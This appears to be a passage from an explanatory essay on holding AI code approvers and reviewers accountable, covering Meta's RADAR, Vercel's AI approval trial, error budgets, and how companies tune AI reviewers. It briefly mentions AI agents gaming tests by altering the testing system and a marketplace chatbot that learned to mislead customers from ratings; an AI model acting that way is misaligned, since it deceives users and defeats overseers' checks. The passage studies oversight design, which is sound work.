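Meta's RADAR excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that AI agents don't alter the testing system without human oversight. This is a sensible precaution against test gaming, though it could easily miss a runbook that edits tests but has no such word in its name.

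### When the approver can lose permission

Vercel, a web-hosting company, made its AI approver's authority depend on later outcomes. In a trial, a model labelled each change high or low risk and approved the low-risk ones (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). Before the trial began, Vercel decided to stop it if either reverts or rolled-back releases exceeded three times their normal rate.

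The limit on reverts was lenient. The trial could continue until the revert rate passed 5.1%, compared with a normal rate of 1.7% for all changes. Developers reverted only 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed during the trial, or about 0.4%. Even if Vercel applied the limit to the automatically approved changes alone, developers could have reverted those 13 times as often as the reviewed ones without ending the trial.

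Developers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped human review. The only rollback connected to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had then approved. These results can't show which kind of review was better, because the numbers are too small and engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed.

Some companies hold the person who releases a change responsible for it. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, AI alone approves more than 19% of changes at the customer-service software company, but the engineer who ships a change must watch it in production and be ready to undo it. This gives the engineer a reason to ask for a human review when a change looks doubtful, though nothing happens to the approving model if the change fails.

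### Reliability budgets

A reliability budget holds a whole team accountable for later outcomes, so nobody has to trace each failure to one approval. The team sets a target, such as handling 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is its budget for errors. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy from Google, requires a team that has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks to stop all releases, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again.

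If the refund shop handles 10,000 refunds a week, a 99.9% target allows 40 wrong refunds in four weeks. A gamed change that gets one refund in 200 wrong would use up the budget in less than a week, provided the shop detects the errors.

What the team does next still depends on the cause. If its own bug used up the budget, it has to work on reliability, but if a company-wide network failure did, it can keep developing new features. Thurgood says the policy is not meant as a punishment, although one of its stated goals is to provide an incentive.

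That incentive is uneven for an individual approver. Approving a risky change probably won't lead to a halt when most of the budget remains, but it could stop everyone's releases when little is left. At that point, a careful approver can also suffer a halt because of other people's mistakes.

Halting releases also creates risks. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a long freeze, unreleased changes build up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards. Meta used to freeze its code during periods such as the holiday season, and originally built its risk score so that low-risk changes could continue during a freeze.

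*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a more gradual response for AI agents, in which they have less freedom to act and people review more of their work as failures use up the budget. This is still only a proposal, but it would give an approving model's operator a reason to care about each failure, not only the one that exhausts the budget.

### What companies use to tune AI reviewers

Apart from risk scores like Meta's, companies mostly tune AI reviewers on developers' reactions, even when they have production records. Rewind, a data-backup company, links each incident report to the AI reviewer's original verdict (North, 2026, *Review is the bottleneck now*), but its weekly adjustments start from engineers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the reviewer's comments. A manager or senior engineer reads a summary and decides what to change. If they tell the reviewer to ignore a certain kind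 of finding, the instruction expires after 90 days unless somebody justifies it again.

Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, automates more of this process by turning developers' reactions and replies, along with human reviewers' comments, into rules for later reviews (Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*). Cursor had previously tuned Bugbot to raise the share of reported bugs that developers fixed before merging, and that share rose from 52% to nearly 80%.

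These reactions arrive quickly and help remove useless warnings. But they depend on what developers believe at the time, much like the immediate ratings from which the marketplace chatbot learned to mislead its customers. A developer who doesn't understand a warning about split refunds may vote it down, and the reviewer may then stop giving it. Comments from human reviewers can correct this only if one of them notices the fault.

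Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, used past incidents to test OpenAI's Codex as a code reviewer. It reconstructed changes that people had approved and that had then contributed to incidents, and had Codex review them as if they were new. In about 22% of the incidents, the engineers responsible for them said that Codex's comments would have made a difference, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026).

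This is promising, but it comes from a customer story by the company that sells Codex, and the 22% is little more than ten incidents. The engineers also knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments. Every change in the test was bad, so the test couldn't measure how many sound changes Codex would have delayed. The refund shop could fix that by mixing in old changes that turned out well, and use the test to choose between reviewers without waiting for another outcome window.

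### What companies reward in human reviewers

Human reviewers may have an incentive to approve quickly even if nobody pays them for approvals. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Among those asked, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. Both problems had become more common since AI began writing code.

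Part of the pressure comes from what managers measure. One developer described needing to merge three changes a week, and another said the company measured speed but not how many rounds of revision a change needed. Under such a system, a reviewer who rejects a colleague's change makes that colleague's numbers worse and gains nothing.

Only 27% of respondents had seen management encourage or reward code review. About six in ten of those put it among the two most helpful measures they had seen, but Newman and colleagues point out that reviewers' liking a measure doesn't show that it works. They recommend making people's reviews visible and citing them in performance evaluations, and they warn that AI makes simple counts of changes or lines of code trivial to game. Counting reviews would have a similar weakness, because a reviewer who approved ten changes without reading them would score higher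 than one who read two.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that their willingness to review AI-written changes depended partly on whether somebody would take responsibility for the changes after merging. That puts the burden on the person submitting the change, much as RADAR puts it on the runbook.

Schemes that would reward reviewers for later outcomes are still mostly proposals. *TrustChain-Review* (2026) proposes fixed rules for rewarding and penalizing code reviewers. It postpones rules that adjust through reinforcement learning until there is reliable evidence from real use, because incomplete or manipulated records could lead to bad decisions.
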